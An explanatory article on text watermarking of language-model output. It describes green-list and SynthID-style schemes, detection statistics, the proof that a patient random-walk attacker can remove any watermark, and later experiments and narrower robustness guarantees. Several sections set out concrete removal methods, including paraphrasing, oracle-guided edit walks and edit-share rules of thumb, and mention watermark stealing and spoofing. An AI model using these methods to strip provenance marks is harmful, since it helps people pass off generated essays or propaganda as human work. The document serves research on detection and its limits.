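# Whether strong watermarking of AI text is impossible

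## What a text watermark is and what would make it strong

A text watermark is a statistical signal that the operator of a language model adds to the model's output during generation, so that a detector can later recognize the text as the model's. The signal is a slight regularity in word choice that readers cannot see, and testing for it requires a program that has been given the pattern. The technique has recently moved from research into products because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machines. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark in the output of the company's newer Claude models. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, described OpenAI's plan to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU from October.

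Many proposed uses of watermarks involve someone who wants to remove them, such as a student who hands in an AI-written essay or a propagandist who posts AI-written news. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under stated assumptions, such a person can always succeed, whatever the watermark. How much the theorem rules out depends on what counts as success.

### How the green list works

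A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, typically from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, based on the prompt and the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, and the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In Anthropic's example, after "The weather today was cold and", "grey" and "overcast" both have a fair chance of coming next, and "sugary" has almost none. Watermarks depend on choices like the one between "grey" and "overcast", where it rarely matters to anyone which word is picked.

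*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark. Before each draw, the program computes a hash of the preceding token, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. This number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list holding a share γ of the tokens and a red list holding the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and draws as before. Because the split depends on the preceding token, the same word can be green in one place and red in another, so the watermark does not favor particular words across the whole text.

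A boost of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², about 7.4. If half the vocabulary is green and the model has many equally good candidates, the chance of drawing a green token rises from 50% to 88%. If one candidate dominates, the boost has almost no effect. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whichever list the name is on. Text that leaves little freedom in the next token (low-entropy text) therefore carries little signal. Most of the watermarked passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed seemed to be ones the model had more or less recited from its training data, or ones that followed a rigid template, such as a list of times and dates.

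The detector does not need the model at all. It rebuilds the green list for each position, counts how many tokens are green, and computes a z-score, which tells how many standard deviations the count lies above what unwatermarked text would give:

z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

Here L is the number of tokens, γL is the green count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. A text with 144 green tokens is 44 above the expected count, so z ≈ 6.2, and fewer than one in a billion unwatermarked texts would score that high. With about 111 green tokens, z is only 1.6, and about 6% of unwatermarked texts would score at least that high. These two scores are close to the averages that Zhang and colleagues measured on 200-token texts before and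 after their attack. Turning 33 of the 200 tokens from green to red is therefore enough to reduce near-certain evidence of a watermark to weak evidence.

Length matters because, for a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of L. A 72% green share gives a z of 3.1 at 50 tokens, 6.2 at 200 and 12.4 at 800. OpenAI's watermark shows the same dependence. According to Rijo, at a target of 1% false alarms, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo also reports that it did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words.

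Some watermarks work without boosting a list of words. Claude carries a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that leaves the model's word probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness used to pick each word. The detector still checks whether the words match a repeatable pattern, so most of what follows applies to both kinds.

### Keys, detectors and false alarms

In the simplest version of the green list, anybody who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists. Zhang and colleagues call a scheme public if everyone can run the detector, and private if running it takes some private information. To make a green list private, the operator feeds the preceding tokens through a function that also depends on a secret key, a private random value that fixes which pattern the watermark uses. An attacker without the key does not know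 which tokens are red and has to edit blindly. (Not quite blindly, perhaps: someone who collects enough of the model's output can estimate the rules, an attack known as watermark stealing.)

When the key is secret, outsiders can check a text only through a service that the key's owner runs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that if the service is open to all, the owner has to monitor it, since an attacker could submit slight variants of a text until one passes. Companies have so far restricted access to their detectors. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, audited Claude from outside in September 2026 without knowing the watermark's parameters or having access to Anthropic's detector. OpenAI gives access to its detector case by case, to approved researchers and expert organizations. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*,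 reported that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal started the family of methods that Claude's watermark belongs to, was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

Whoever runs the detector must also choose the z-score at which it flags a text as watermarked. This threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged. A threshold of 1.645 gives a rate of 5%. In the 200-token example, it requires 112 green tokens, so the text with 111 falls just short. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which requires about 128 green tokens and gives a rate of 3 in 100,000.

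A 5% false positive rate is a common standard in statistics, but it is far too high for a teacher. If 300 honest students each hand in an essay, a detector with that rate wrongly flags 15 of them on average. At 1% it flags three on average, and the chance that it flags none is only about one in twenty. At the threshold of 4, the chance of any false flag falls below 1%. Zhang and colleagues want a very low rate for this reason, since professors may test hundreds or thousands of submissions. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, from the think tank Brookings, says even 1% is unlikely to be good enough for education. Anthropic had not yet published a false positive rate for Claude's watermark when Stan (2026) looked into it in August for *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*.

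A higher threshold makes the detector miss more watermarked text. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests on 200-token texts, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 reduced the share of watermarked texts detected from 98.4% to 97.8% with a boost of δ = 2, and from 77% to 50% with a boost of δ = 1. The operator can compensate with a stronger boost, but that may distort the writing.

Zhang and colleagues' proof depends partly on how they define the false positive rate. For a given prompt and text, it is the probability that the detector flags the text when the key is drawn at random. If this probability is low for every text, the detector can be trusted without knowing anything about how people write. Tools that classify text as human or machine-written by its style cannot give such a guarantee. A low rate for every text also implies that, for a typical key, only a small share of the possible good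 answers to a prompt carry the mark.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Removal, also called erasure or scrubbing, means changing a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it. Forgery, or spoofing, means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues use "strength" to refer only to resistance to removal.

A watermark is strong, by their definition, if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it "without causing significant quality degradation". A weak watermark "only resists removal by a well-specified set of transformations". At a minimum, the detector of a weak scheme must flag text copied and pasted unchanged. A better one also flags text that stays close to the original by some measure, such as the number of words edited. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plain-language account of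 the same work, allow the attacker to query the watermarked model, but not to look inside any other model of comparable ability. Without that limit, the attacker would not need to remove the watermark, because they could use an equally good unmarked model instead.

Zhang and colleagues assume a function Q that scores the quality of any response y to a prompt x from 0 to 1. The attacker receives x and a watermarked response y and returns a new response y′. The attack succeeds if the detector does not flag y′ and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). Zhang and colleagues mention that the definition could also allow a small loss of quality, but they leave this out for simplicity.

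Suppose a company marks its model's output by adding the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model" at the end. A detector that looks for this sentence catches all of the model's output and hardly ever flags other text. The label also survives copying and pasting, so it passes the minimum test for a weak watermark. It is not a strong watermark, because anyone can delete the sentence without making the text worse.

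Swapping a few words is a harder test, and the green-list scheme withstands it well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, from a strict version of the scheme that forbids red tokens. An attacker changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, the changed token and the next one, whose green list depends on it. In the worst case, where the attacker knows the lists, 600 green tokens remain and z is still about 6.3. An attacker who edits blindly would leave about 800 green tokens, for a z-score near 19. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. A weak watermark is one meant to survive only a stated amount of editing like this, and for some schemes there are proofs that it does.

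The weaker watermarks in commercial products survive less editing. Rijo reports OpenAI figures that put detection at 17% once 25% of the words have changed. Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing at least partly, but not a rewrite of every word. Neither example counts against a weak watermark unless its operator promised that it would survive that much editing.

Now suppose the student hands in a different essay, which answers the same question and would earn the same grade but argues another thesis with other examples. The student made it from the watermarked essay through a long series of changes, each of which preserved its quality. A weak watermark doesn't have to survive this, since hardly any of the original wording is left. A strong watermark must still be detectable, and if the detector misses it, the attack has succeeded.

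### Quality or meaning

Much of the later dispute is about this example, because other researchers would not count it as removal. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) defines scrubbing as producing a valid paraphrase that the detector does not flag, so the attacker has to preserve the text's meaning. Zhang and colleagues require only that the new text answer the prompt as well as the original did. This makes the attacker's task easier, and it also makes it easier to prove that the attacker can succeed.

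Their main reason for this definition is that it matches what attackers want. A student who needs a grade does not care which essay earns it, and a propagandist who needs an article that discredits a candidate can presumably use any of many. A definition that required attackers to preserve the first draft's meaning could count a watermark as strong even if these people could remove it by changing the meaning.

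Their second reason comes from how watermarking works. A scheme with few false positives needs a large supply of good answers to each prompt, from which the key selects a small part to carry the mark. If a prompt has only one correct answer in one correct format, that answer can't carry a watermark. Watermarking therefore already relies on good answers being interchangeable, so it seems fair to let the attacker replace one good answer with another.

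But some people do need to keep the meaning. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) mentions communications teams that use Claude to clean up or translate press releases they have drafted themselves. If such a team wants to remove the watermark, it can't just use a different press release of equal quality. The same goes for a researcher who had a model write up a set of measurements, or for anyone who wants to hide where a particular text came from. It is also doubtful whether the wholly different essay is still the model's work in any sense that a detector should report. Anthropic says it is "arguable" whether a completely rewritten text can still be called AI-generated.

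The definition already covers part of the objection. Q grades a response against its prompt, and the team's prompt contains the draft. A version that announced another product would mistranslate the draft and score badly, so in this case preserving quality requires preserving meaning. Such a prompt also allows fewer good answers, which leaves less room for both the attack and the watermark.

The objection still holds when the prompt was loose and the user became attached to a particular answer only after seeing it. Suppose someone asks for an essay on free trade, likes the argument in the response, and wants to publish it as their own. An equally good essay with a different argument is no substitute for this person, and Q's grade does not reflect the difference. Zhang and colleagues allow for this case when they name tracing the origin of the exact text that was marked as one remaining use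 of weak watermarks.

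## The proof that a patient attacker can remove any watermark

Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem by describing an attack that uses no knowledge of the watermark. The attacker makes a small random change to the watermarked text, keeps the change if the text is still good enough, and repeats this many times. The final text is a more or less random pick from all the good answers to the prompt. Few of these carry the watermark, so the detector will probably not flag the final text.

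### What the proof assumes

The watermark must have a low false positive rate in the sense defined earlier, at most ε_pos for every prompt and text. Without this condition the theorem would be false, since nobody can evade a detector that flags everything.

The attacker needs a quality oracle, a black box that returns the score Q(x, y) for any prompt x and text y. It has to be accurate only up to the quality that the model itself reaches. In a short talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) gives the example of a student who can't see inside the model but can ask it to grade an essay. The idea is that checking is no harder than writing, so a model that can write a good essay should be able to recognize one.

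The small changes come from a perturbation oracle, P, which takes a prompt and a text and returns a randomly altered text. In practice P can be a small open model that blanks out a few words and fills the gap. Many of its changes may lower the text's score. The proof requires only that, for any text P receives, the altered version scores at least as high as the original with probability at least ε_pert, a fixed number above zero.

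The remaining premise concerns the graph of good answers. Each text that scores at least q is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if P can turn the first text into the second in a single step. This graph must be irreducible, which means that the attacker can get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. It must also be aperiodic, which rules out walks that cycle through parts of the graph at fixed intervals, such as one that is always in the same half after an even number of steps. Under these two conditions, the probability of finding the walk at each point settles to a fixed value, wherever the walk began. These values form the stationary distribution, and the mixing time is the number of steps it takes to come within a small error, ε_dist, of it. Barak calls the assumptions natural but open to debate. Most of the debate has been about the graph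 and the quality oracle, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both.

### Why the end point does not depend on the key

The attacker first uses the quality oracle to score the watermarked text, which gives q₀. They then send the text to P and score the result. If the new score is at least q₀, the new text replaces the old one. If it is lower, they keep the old text and send it to P again. Because every new score is compared with q₀ and not with the latest score, the quality may rise and fall along the way but can't drop below q₀. The final text therefore meets the requirement of being as good as the original.

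Once the walk has mixed, the final text is practically a draw from the stationary distribution, which depends only on P, Q and the cutoff below which the attacker rejects texts. The attacker set up both oracles without the key, so the final text is as unrelated to the key as one written by a person who has never heard of the watermark, and the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos. Allowing for the small error in mixing, the attacker escapes detection with probability at least (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist). This holds whether the operator hid the signal in the choice of synonyms or in the plot of a story, because the signal was a property of the starting text and the walk's position no longer depends on that text.

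This argument has a gap, though. The cutoff q₀ is the score of the watermarked text, and the key influenced that text. In the full proof, in an appendix, Zhang and colleagues call the stationary distribution independent of the key because P was fixed before the operator drew the key. This is right for any cutoff chosen in advance. They also make sure that the range of cutoffs covered by the theorem does not depend on the key, but they do not discuss q₀'s dependence on it.

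A contrived scheme shows how this could matter. Suppose there are 100 quality grades and the key picks one of them. The model writes only answers of that grade, and the detector flags every answer of that grade. Any fixed text carries the mark for at most one key in a hundred, so the false positive rate is at most 1%. Suppose also that at every grade the worse answers vastly outnumber the better ones. An attacker who accepts every answer at or above the starting grade will usually end up at that grade, and the detector will flag the result.

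The repair is fairly simple. If the score can take only m different values, there are only m possible cutoffs, and for each one the detector flags at most ε_pos of the stationary distribution, averaged over keys. The detector therefore flags the end point with probability at most m × ε_pos, plus the mixing error. With ten grades and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, m × ε_pos is 3 in 10,000. An attacker whose oracle gives finer scores can round the starting score down to the nearest of ten grades, which loses a little quality. The theorem as stated needs this correction, but the correction changes little for a watermark with a very low false positive rate.

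### How often the attack succeeds

By Theorem 2 of the paper, the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the watermark's false positive rate. The attack takes on the order of t_max/ε_pert queries to P, where t_max is the longest mixing time over all the prompts and models considered and ε_pert is the probability that P preserves quality. In a corollary, the false positive rate is 1/10 and P preserves quality half the time, and the attack succeeds with probability of about 9/20.

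A success rate of 45% is well short of removing any watermark at will. The factor of one half comes from how little the theorem assumes. It requires a well-behaved graph only for cutoffs at or above the median quality of the watermarked model's answers, and up to half of all starting texts score lower than that. Theorem 6, the extended version, replaces the median with any percentile v and gives the chance of success as a product:

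(1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × (chance that P yields enough acceptable changes)

The last factor is close to 1 if the attacker allows for enough failed attempts. With v = 5 and both error rates at 1%, the product is then 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.93. In exchange, the assumption about the graph has to hold for a wider range of quality levels.

Neither theorem estimates the mixing time for real text. Zhang and colleagues give a general bound, which is standard for reversible walks (those that look statistically the same when run backward):

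mixing time ≤ constant × 1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min × ε_dist))

Here π_min is the stationary probability of the least likely text. The number g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the walk tends to get stuck in one region. The number of possible texts enters the formula only through a logarithm, so it is a smaller obstacle than getting stuck. If the good answers formed two large clusters joined by a few rare intermediate texts, 1 − g would be tiny. The theorem would still hold, but the walk could take too long to be practical.

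### A toy walk

A toy example, much simpler than real text, shows how these numbers behave. The text has 200 independent slots, each holding a green or a red word. At the start 144 are green, so the z-score starts at about 6.2, as in the earlier example of a green-list watermark. At each step the attacker picks a slot at random and redraws its word without harming the text's quality. The new word is green half the time.

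Each step redraws one slot in 200, so the expected surplus of green words shrinks by 0.5% per step:

expected z after t steps ≈ 6.2 × 0.995ᵗ

The expected z-score falls to 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, after about 88 steps, and to 1.645 after about 266. After 266 steps, roughly 53 slots still hold their original word. Redrawing every slot at least once takes about 1,200 steps on average, because the attacker keeps landing on slots already redrawn. Full mixing is therefore sufficient to remove the watermark but not always necessary, since most of the evidence this detector measures is gone long before the text loses all connection with the original.

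The toy walk has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of green and red, a number with 61 digits. For this walk g is 0.995, and the mixing bound, with an error of 1%, is about 29,000 steps. That is far more than the attacker needs, but tiny compared with the number of patterns. If P spoiled the text half the time, the attacker would need about 2,400 attempts for 1,200 accepted changes, and 2,600 attempts would almost certainly be enough. Allowing for failures in this way brings the last factor in Theorem 6 close to 1.

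The proof relies on full mixing, even though 266 steps defeat the green list, because it covers every possible detector, including more sensitive ones. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2023 proof, points out that the earlier result shows the walk eventually succeeds but gives no exact condition for when removal occurs. The paper proves a sharper limit for watermarks that encode a string of bits in the output. Once an attacker can change more than half of the bits, each independently of the others, no detector can reliably recognize the altered string without also flagging unrelated strings. The paper also constructs schemes that survive when the attacker can change less than half.

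This limit requires no oracles, but it doesn't establish whether the altered text is any good. In the toy walk, redrawing a slot changes its color half the time, so redrawing all of them changes about half the colors, which is right at the limit. After 266 steps, only about 37% of the slots differ in color from the original, so a watermark with a stronger signal than the green list could in principle still be detectable then.

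### Prompts with one good answer, and better models

The walk can't start if a prompt has only one acceptable answer, because P then has no other answer to offer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the solution to n linear equations in n variables, in a fixed format. They point out that such an answer can't carry a watermark either. They add that a watermarked model has to produce a good answer nearly every time, whereas P can fail often because the attacker can discard the failures.

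The reply works for prompts with a single answer, but it shows only that a watermark requires many good answers. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move from one good answer to another through small changes.

Zhang and colleagues also expect the balance to shift toward the attacker as models improve. Edelman and colleagues explain that a more capable model provides new ways to build both oracles but does not make a watermark easier to embed. The attacker can even use the watermarked model as the quality oracle, because a yes-or-no answer or a single number is too short to hold a watermark. If the attacker used that model to rewrite a passage, though, the new words could carry a new watermark. The claim rests on the premise that checking is easier than writing, which Zhang and colleagues say they "posit, without formal proof".

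A thought experiment supports this claim. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and a hash function assigns every text a random-looking number between 1 and 2²⁵⁶. The attacker asks for a good answer whose number is below 2²⁵⁶/N. Each good answer meets this condition with probability 1/N, so on average one does. When only one qualifies, a model that complies must give that answer and cannot alter it to add a watermark. The attacker does not know N but can search for it by raising and lowering the limit. When no answer qualifies, which happens about 37% of the time for large N, the attacker can change the hash slightly and try again.

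Zhang and colleagues stress that their attack does not work this way. In 2023, models could not evaluate even simple hash functions, and they did worse as a prompt added more conditions. Models can now run code, which largely removes the first limit. Finding the one answer that qualifies is harder. A 200-word text with two equally good options for each word has 2²⁰⁰ good versions, and with a cryptographic hash the only known way to find the right one is to try them, which no computer could do. Zhang and colleagues allow for a simpler hash, where a clever model might find a shortcut. So the experiment gives reason to think that a model able to follow arbitrarily complex instructions couldn't watermark its output against the user's wishes, but it is weaker evidence about models that will actually exist.

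### The 2023 experiments

Zhang and colleagues also implemented the attack and tested it on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They gave the model the first 20 tokens of a news article and had it write the next 200 under each of three watermarks. The first was the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The second, Unigram, uses a single green list for the whole text, which makes the signal harder to remove by editing. The third, EXP, uses the key to steer the random draws and leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average over keys.

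The perturbation oracle was T5-XL, an older and weaker language model, which replaced six consecutive words at a time. The quality oracle was a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. GPT-3.5 usually provided a second check, for errors such as bad grammar and repetition. If many of the perturbation oracle's suggestions in a row failed, the attack undid its latest accepted change and continued from there.

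GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, then compared each result with the watermarked original. It judged each pair in both orders, because it tends to favor whichever text comes first. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0.

| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
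| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

For all three watermarks, the average evidence fell below the 5% standard, and GPT-4 seldom strongly preferred the original. But GPT-4's scores probably overstate how well the attack preserves quality. Slight preferences count as zero, so a small but consistent loss of quality would not show up. Zhang and colleagues also averaged quality only over the texts they attacked successfully, and they removed low-quality watermarked texts, such as very repetitive ones, before they began.

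They tracked the z-score and the quality step by step for only 12 texts. On average the z-score declined steadily, while GPT-4's quality score fluctuated around zero. In one example, a story about a college football player from Iowa, z fell from 7.34 to 5.35 after five accepted changes, to 4.59 after ten and to 2.78 after fifteen. GPT-4 rated the new version equal to the original each time, but the story's meaning had changed. The player, who had come to Indianapolis by bus, now drove there from Iowa City "straight down the I-35 corridor", a highway that goes through neither city. His quote had also changed, from "I'm not a benchwarmer" to "I always stand out".

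To check that T5 could not have written the articles itself, Zhang and colleagues had it produce 40 continuations from scratch. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked Llama text in all 40 comparisons, whichever text came first. They conclude that the quality oracle was crucial. The test shows that a weak model can help remove a watermark from text it couldn't have written. But it doesn't isolate the oracle's effect, because T5 also had the rest of Llama's article to work from when it filled a gap. Running the same walk without the quality check would have shown whether the oracle was crucial.

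GPT-3.5 was also an awkward choice of checker because it wrote better than Llama-2-7B, so an attacker with access to it could have asked it for the whole article. The theorem is meant to cover attackers weaker than the model under attack. The runs that relied on GPT-3.5 did not test that case, though the experiment still shows how the walk behaves.

A version of the attack that repainted small squares of a picture also weakened two image watermarks. It raised the average p-value (the chance that an unmarked image would score as high) from below 0.00002 to 0.06 for one and 0.21 for the other, with a slight loss of image quality.

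In the basic setup for the text runs, Zhang and colleagues also used the detector, which a real attacker might not have. They scored every intermediate text with it and stopped once z dropped below 1.645, which partly explains why the green-list average ended up just under that value. An attacker without access to the detector has to guess when to stop. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest continuing until about 70% of the words in a 500-word text are new, a rule of thumb that does not come from the theorem.

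## How defenders of watermarking reply: doubtful assumptions and narrower promises

Defenders of watermarking mostly accept the theorem but dispute how much follows from it. Some doubt that its premises hold for real text. Others give up on strong watermarks and promise only that a watermark will survive a limited amount of editing, or an attacker with limited means.

### Whether the walk forgets its starting point

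Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the attack on a larger scale than the 2023 experiments. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a far stronger model than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, to generate stories, essays and news articles of about 650 words under three watermarks. The first was a green list. The second, SIR, chooses its green words according to the meaning of the preceding text, and the third, Adaptive, marks only the places where the model has a real choice of words. Seven perturbation oracles then edited the texts for 100 to 1,000 steps, with edits ranging from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document.

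Nobody can compute the mixing time of such a walk, so the researchers looked for signs of poor mixing. They took two answers to the same prompt, started a walk from one of them, and had a language model guess which answer the edited text came from. After full mixing, the guesses would be right only half the time. Llama-3.1-70B identified the source in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified the rest. In another 54 tests, with 500 sentence rewrites each and more similar starting texts, the source could again be identified every time.

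The walks had therefore not mixed, and too little editing is an unlikely explanation. The sentence rewriter changed about 31 words per step, so 150 steps changed several times as many words as the text contained. But a program that paraphrases sentences tends to preserve their meaning. After 108 rewrites, an essay on space exploration still included the original's point that NASA's Artemis program might find helium-3 on the Moon for use in fusion.

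This result removes the theorem's guarantee for these oracles and numbers of steps, but it does not show that the watermark survives. The guessing model had the original text to compare with, while a watermark detector has only the key, and a green list does not encode subject matter such as helium-3. In the toy walk, when the z-score fell below the 5% standard and the detector would have missed the text, about a quarter of the words were still the original ones, so anyone with the original would have recognized it at once.

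### Good answers with no path between them

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that an attacker can get from any good answer to any other. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. Small edits can turn one into the other only by passing through texts that mix the two, and most of these would be muddled. An attacker who rejects every text below the quality cutoff would never get from one story to the other. The good answers would then fall into separate groups, and the graph would lack the irreducibility that the theorem requires.

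This is a thought experiment, and they say the attacker could get around the problem by tolerating brief dips in quality or making larger edits. But in their runs, larger edits were rejected more often and could be slow. The quality judge approved 36% to 54% of whole-document rewrites, compared with 67% to 82% of smaller edits, and the slowest rewriter took more than three and a half minutes per step.

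An attacker may not need to cross between islands. Someone with a watermarked *Star Wars* can stay on that island if it holds enough different wordings. The false positive rate limits how much of any fixed island the detector flags, averaged over keys. The key may influence which island the walk is on, because it influences the starting text, but the earlier fix for the cutoff also works here. With m islands, the detector flags the end point with probability at most m × ε_pos, plus the error from incomplete mixing within the island. For 100 islands and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, m × ε_pos is 0.3%.

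With a million islands the bound is useless, and a watermark could in principle survive if its signal were in the plot. The key would help decide which of a vast number of stories the model tells, and rewording the text would not change which story it is. Green lists and SynthID-Text put their signal in the choice of words, so disconnected plots give them little protection.

### Judges that make mistakes

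The attack also needs a reliable judge of quality. To test this premise, Harel-Canada and colleagues compared 795 edited texts with their originals, without knowing which was which, and then checked whether automated judges agreed. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained further on these human verdicts, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 is a single score that falls when a judge approves bad edits or rejects good ones. GPT-4o was too expensive for long attacks, so they used a smaller reward model with an F1 of 69.8%. In the test, people had judged about a third of the edits the smaller model approved to be worse than the original.

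These figures are evidence against the claim that checking is easier than writing. However, rejecting a good edit only wastes the attacker's time, while approving a bad one can spoil the text. Llama-3.1-70B, when told that one text was an edited version of the other, had an F1 of only 67%, but people agreed with 85% of its approvals. A patient attacker might prefer that judge, though if 15% of its approvals are wrong, many bad edits could still get through over 150 steps.

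The judges were also models from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough to sustain the attack. The 77.4% is therefore better read as a measurement of those judges than as a limit on what an attacker can do now.

### How often removal worked

Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, a threshold that about 2.3% of unmarked texts would exceed. Removal succeeded 26.1% of the time on average across the 21 combinations of watermark and editing method. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 of the successful texts per combination with the originals and judged 117 of 289 to be at least as good. After each combination was corrected for its share of degraded texts,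 the average success rate fell to 10.5%.

These averages include methods that hardly work, such as single-word edits, which never removed the Adaptive watermark. An attacker would choose the best method, and the highest success rates were 45% against Adaptive and 75% and 57% against the other two watermarks. After human review, the highest rates were 18%, 49% and 23%. An attacker who could query the detector and stop at the lowest score would have succeeded up to 49%, 88% and 89% of the time, before any review of quality. A watermark that small open models can remove from even one text in five isn't strong in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

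The reviewed rates are rough. The 49% depends on 13 favorable verdicts out of 20, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 32% to 61%. The volunteers could also declare a tie, but the paper does not report how often they did. If ties were rare, an edited text as good as its original would still lose about half of its comparisons, so the review would cut the success rate in half even if the edits had not lowered quality.

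The 795 earlier comparisons weaken this objection. The judges preferred the original 441 times and the edited text 13 times, and declared 341 ties. The edits nearly always made no visible difference or made the text worse, so the loss of quality was real. Some of that loss may come from the attack's setup. The attack allowed the reward model's score to deviate by 0.46 points from the original's, whereas the attacker in the theorem accepts no drop. The average score fell from 0.35 to 0.03.

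The 2023 experiments were also too lenient in judging quality, while this study was too strict. Zhang and colleagues counted a slight preference for the original as no preference, whereas this study counted any preference for the original as a failed attack. A student who would accept a slightly worse essay should expect a success rate between the raw and the reviewed figures. On this evidence, a low-resource version of the attack was unreliable in 2025, but it worked too often for any of the three watermarks to count as strong.

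### Promises about limited editing

Other defenders settle for weak watermarks, some of which have been proved to survive limited editing. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe a proof by Zhao and colleagues for Unigram, the scheme that uses a single green list for the whole text. Each edited token can change the detection score only by a bounded amount, so the number of edits needed to remove the watermark grows in proportion to the text's length.

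In the example of 200 tokens, 144 of them green, a detector with a threshold of z = 4 flags the text as long as at least 129 tokens are green. Replacing one token removes at most one green token, so even an attacker who knows the green list must replace at least 16 tokens to evade detection. For a text of 800 tokens with the same share of green, the minimum is 120 replacements, or 15% of the tokens instead of 8%. An attacker who doesn't know the list would need about 73 replacements in the shorter text, since many would replace red tokens or introduce new green ones.

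Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes instead guarantee that the detector can recognize a watermark even after substantial tampering, and that nobody without the key can tell the watermarked text from ordinary output. Like any error-correcting code, a pseudorandom code adds redundancy to a string of symbols so that a receiver can still recognize it after some of the symbols have changed. Its valid strings (codewords) also look like random noise to anyone without the key, so a model can use one in place of the random numbers that settle its choice of words.

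Such codes are subject to the limit that Francati and colleagues proved, which for bits is half of the encoded symbols. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a share of 1 − 1/q, or three quarters for an alphabet of four. The limit holds because an attacker can replace every symbol with one drawn at random from the alphabet. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so a share of about 1 − 1/q changes. The result is a random string, which the detector can't flag unless it also flags random strings in general. Lowering the detector's standards does not help much, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all random strings would still miss about half of the tampered ones.

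A suitable code can survive every attack that stays within its limit, because a statistical trace remains for it to detect. This is compatible with the 2023 proof, in which the random walk succeeds by continuing past the limit.

The limit counts encoded symbols, and how many of these one replaced word changes depends on the scheme, so "half the bits" does not mean half the words. Francati and colleagues observe that removing a watermark from text typically takes extensive edits that alter the content, so even a limited guarantee can be worth having. Zhang and colleagues concede that weak watermarks can still be used to trace the exact text that was marked.

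### Attackers with limited effort

Proofs of this kind count edits, but a paraphraser can easily change most of the words in a text. Diaa and colleagues therefore define robustness by what an attacker achieves with a fixed amount of effort, such as a set number of candidate rewrites. At a given false positive rate, a watermark is (ε, q̄)-robust against an attack if the attack has at most probability ε of both evading the detector and keeping a content score of at least q̄. The score measures how well the new text preserves the content of the watermarked one, so a different essay of equal quality would not count as a success. Diaa and colleagues also restrict the attacker to models weaker than the provider's.

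The watermarks they test are based on the meaning of whole sentences. A program called an encoder turns each sentence into a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and the key selects some regions of this space. The model drafts sentences until one falls in a selected region. Rewording a sentence should move its point only slightly, so the mark should survive.

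Their attack uses a small open model to propose up to 64 versions of each sentence and keeps the one that a public encoder places farthest from the original. It can also reorder, split or merge sentences. Against k-SemStamp, a scheme from 2024, paraphrasing sentence by sentence had removed the mark from 5.2% of texts while keeping a content score of 90%. The new attack succeeded on 33.3%. Diaa and colleagues then built a sturdier scheme, k-SwordStamp, which reduced the attack's success rate to 10.8%. But the model had to draft about 107 candidates per sentence instead of 5, and the text quality rating fell from 80.6% to 76.2%.

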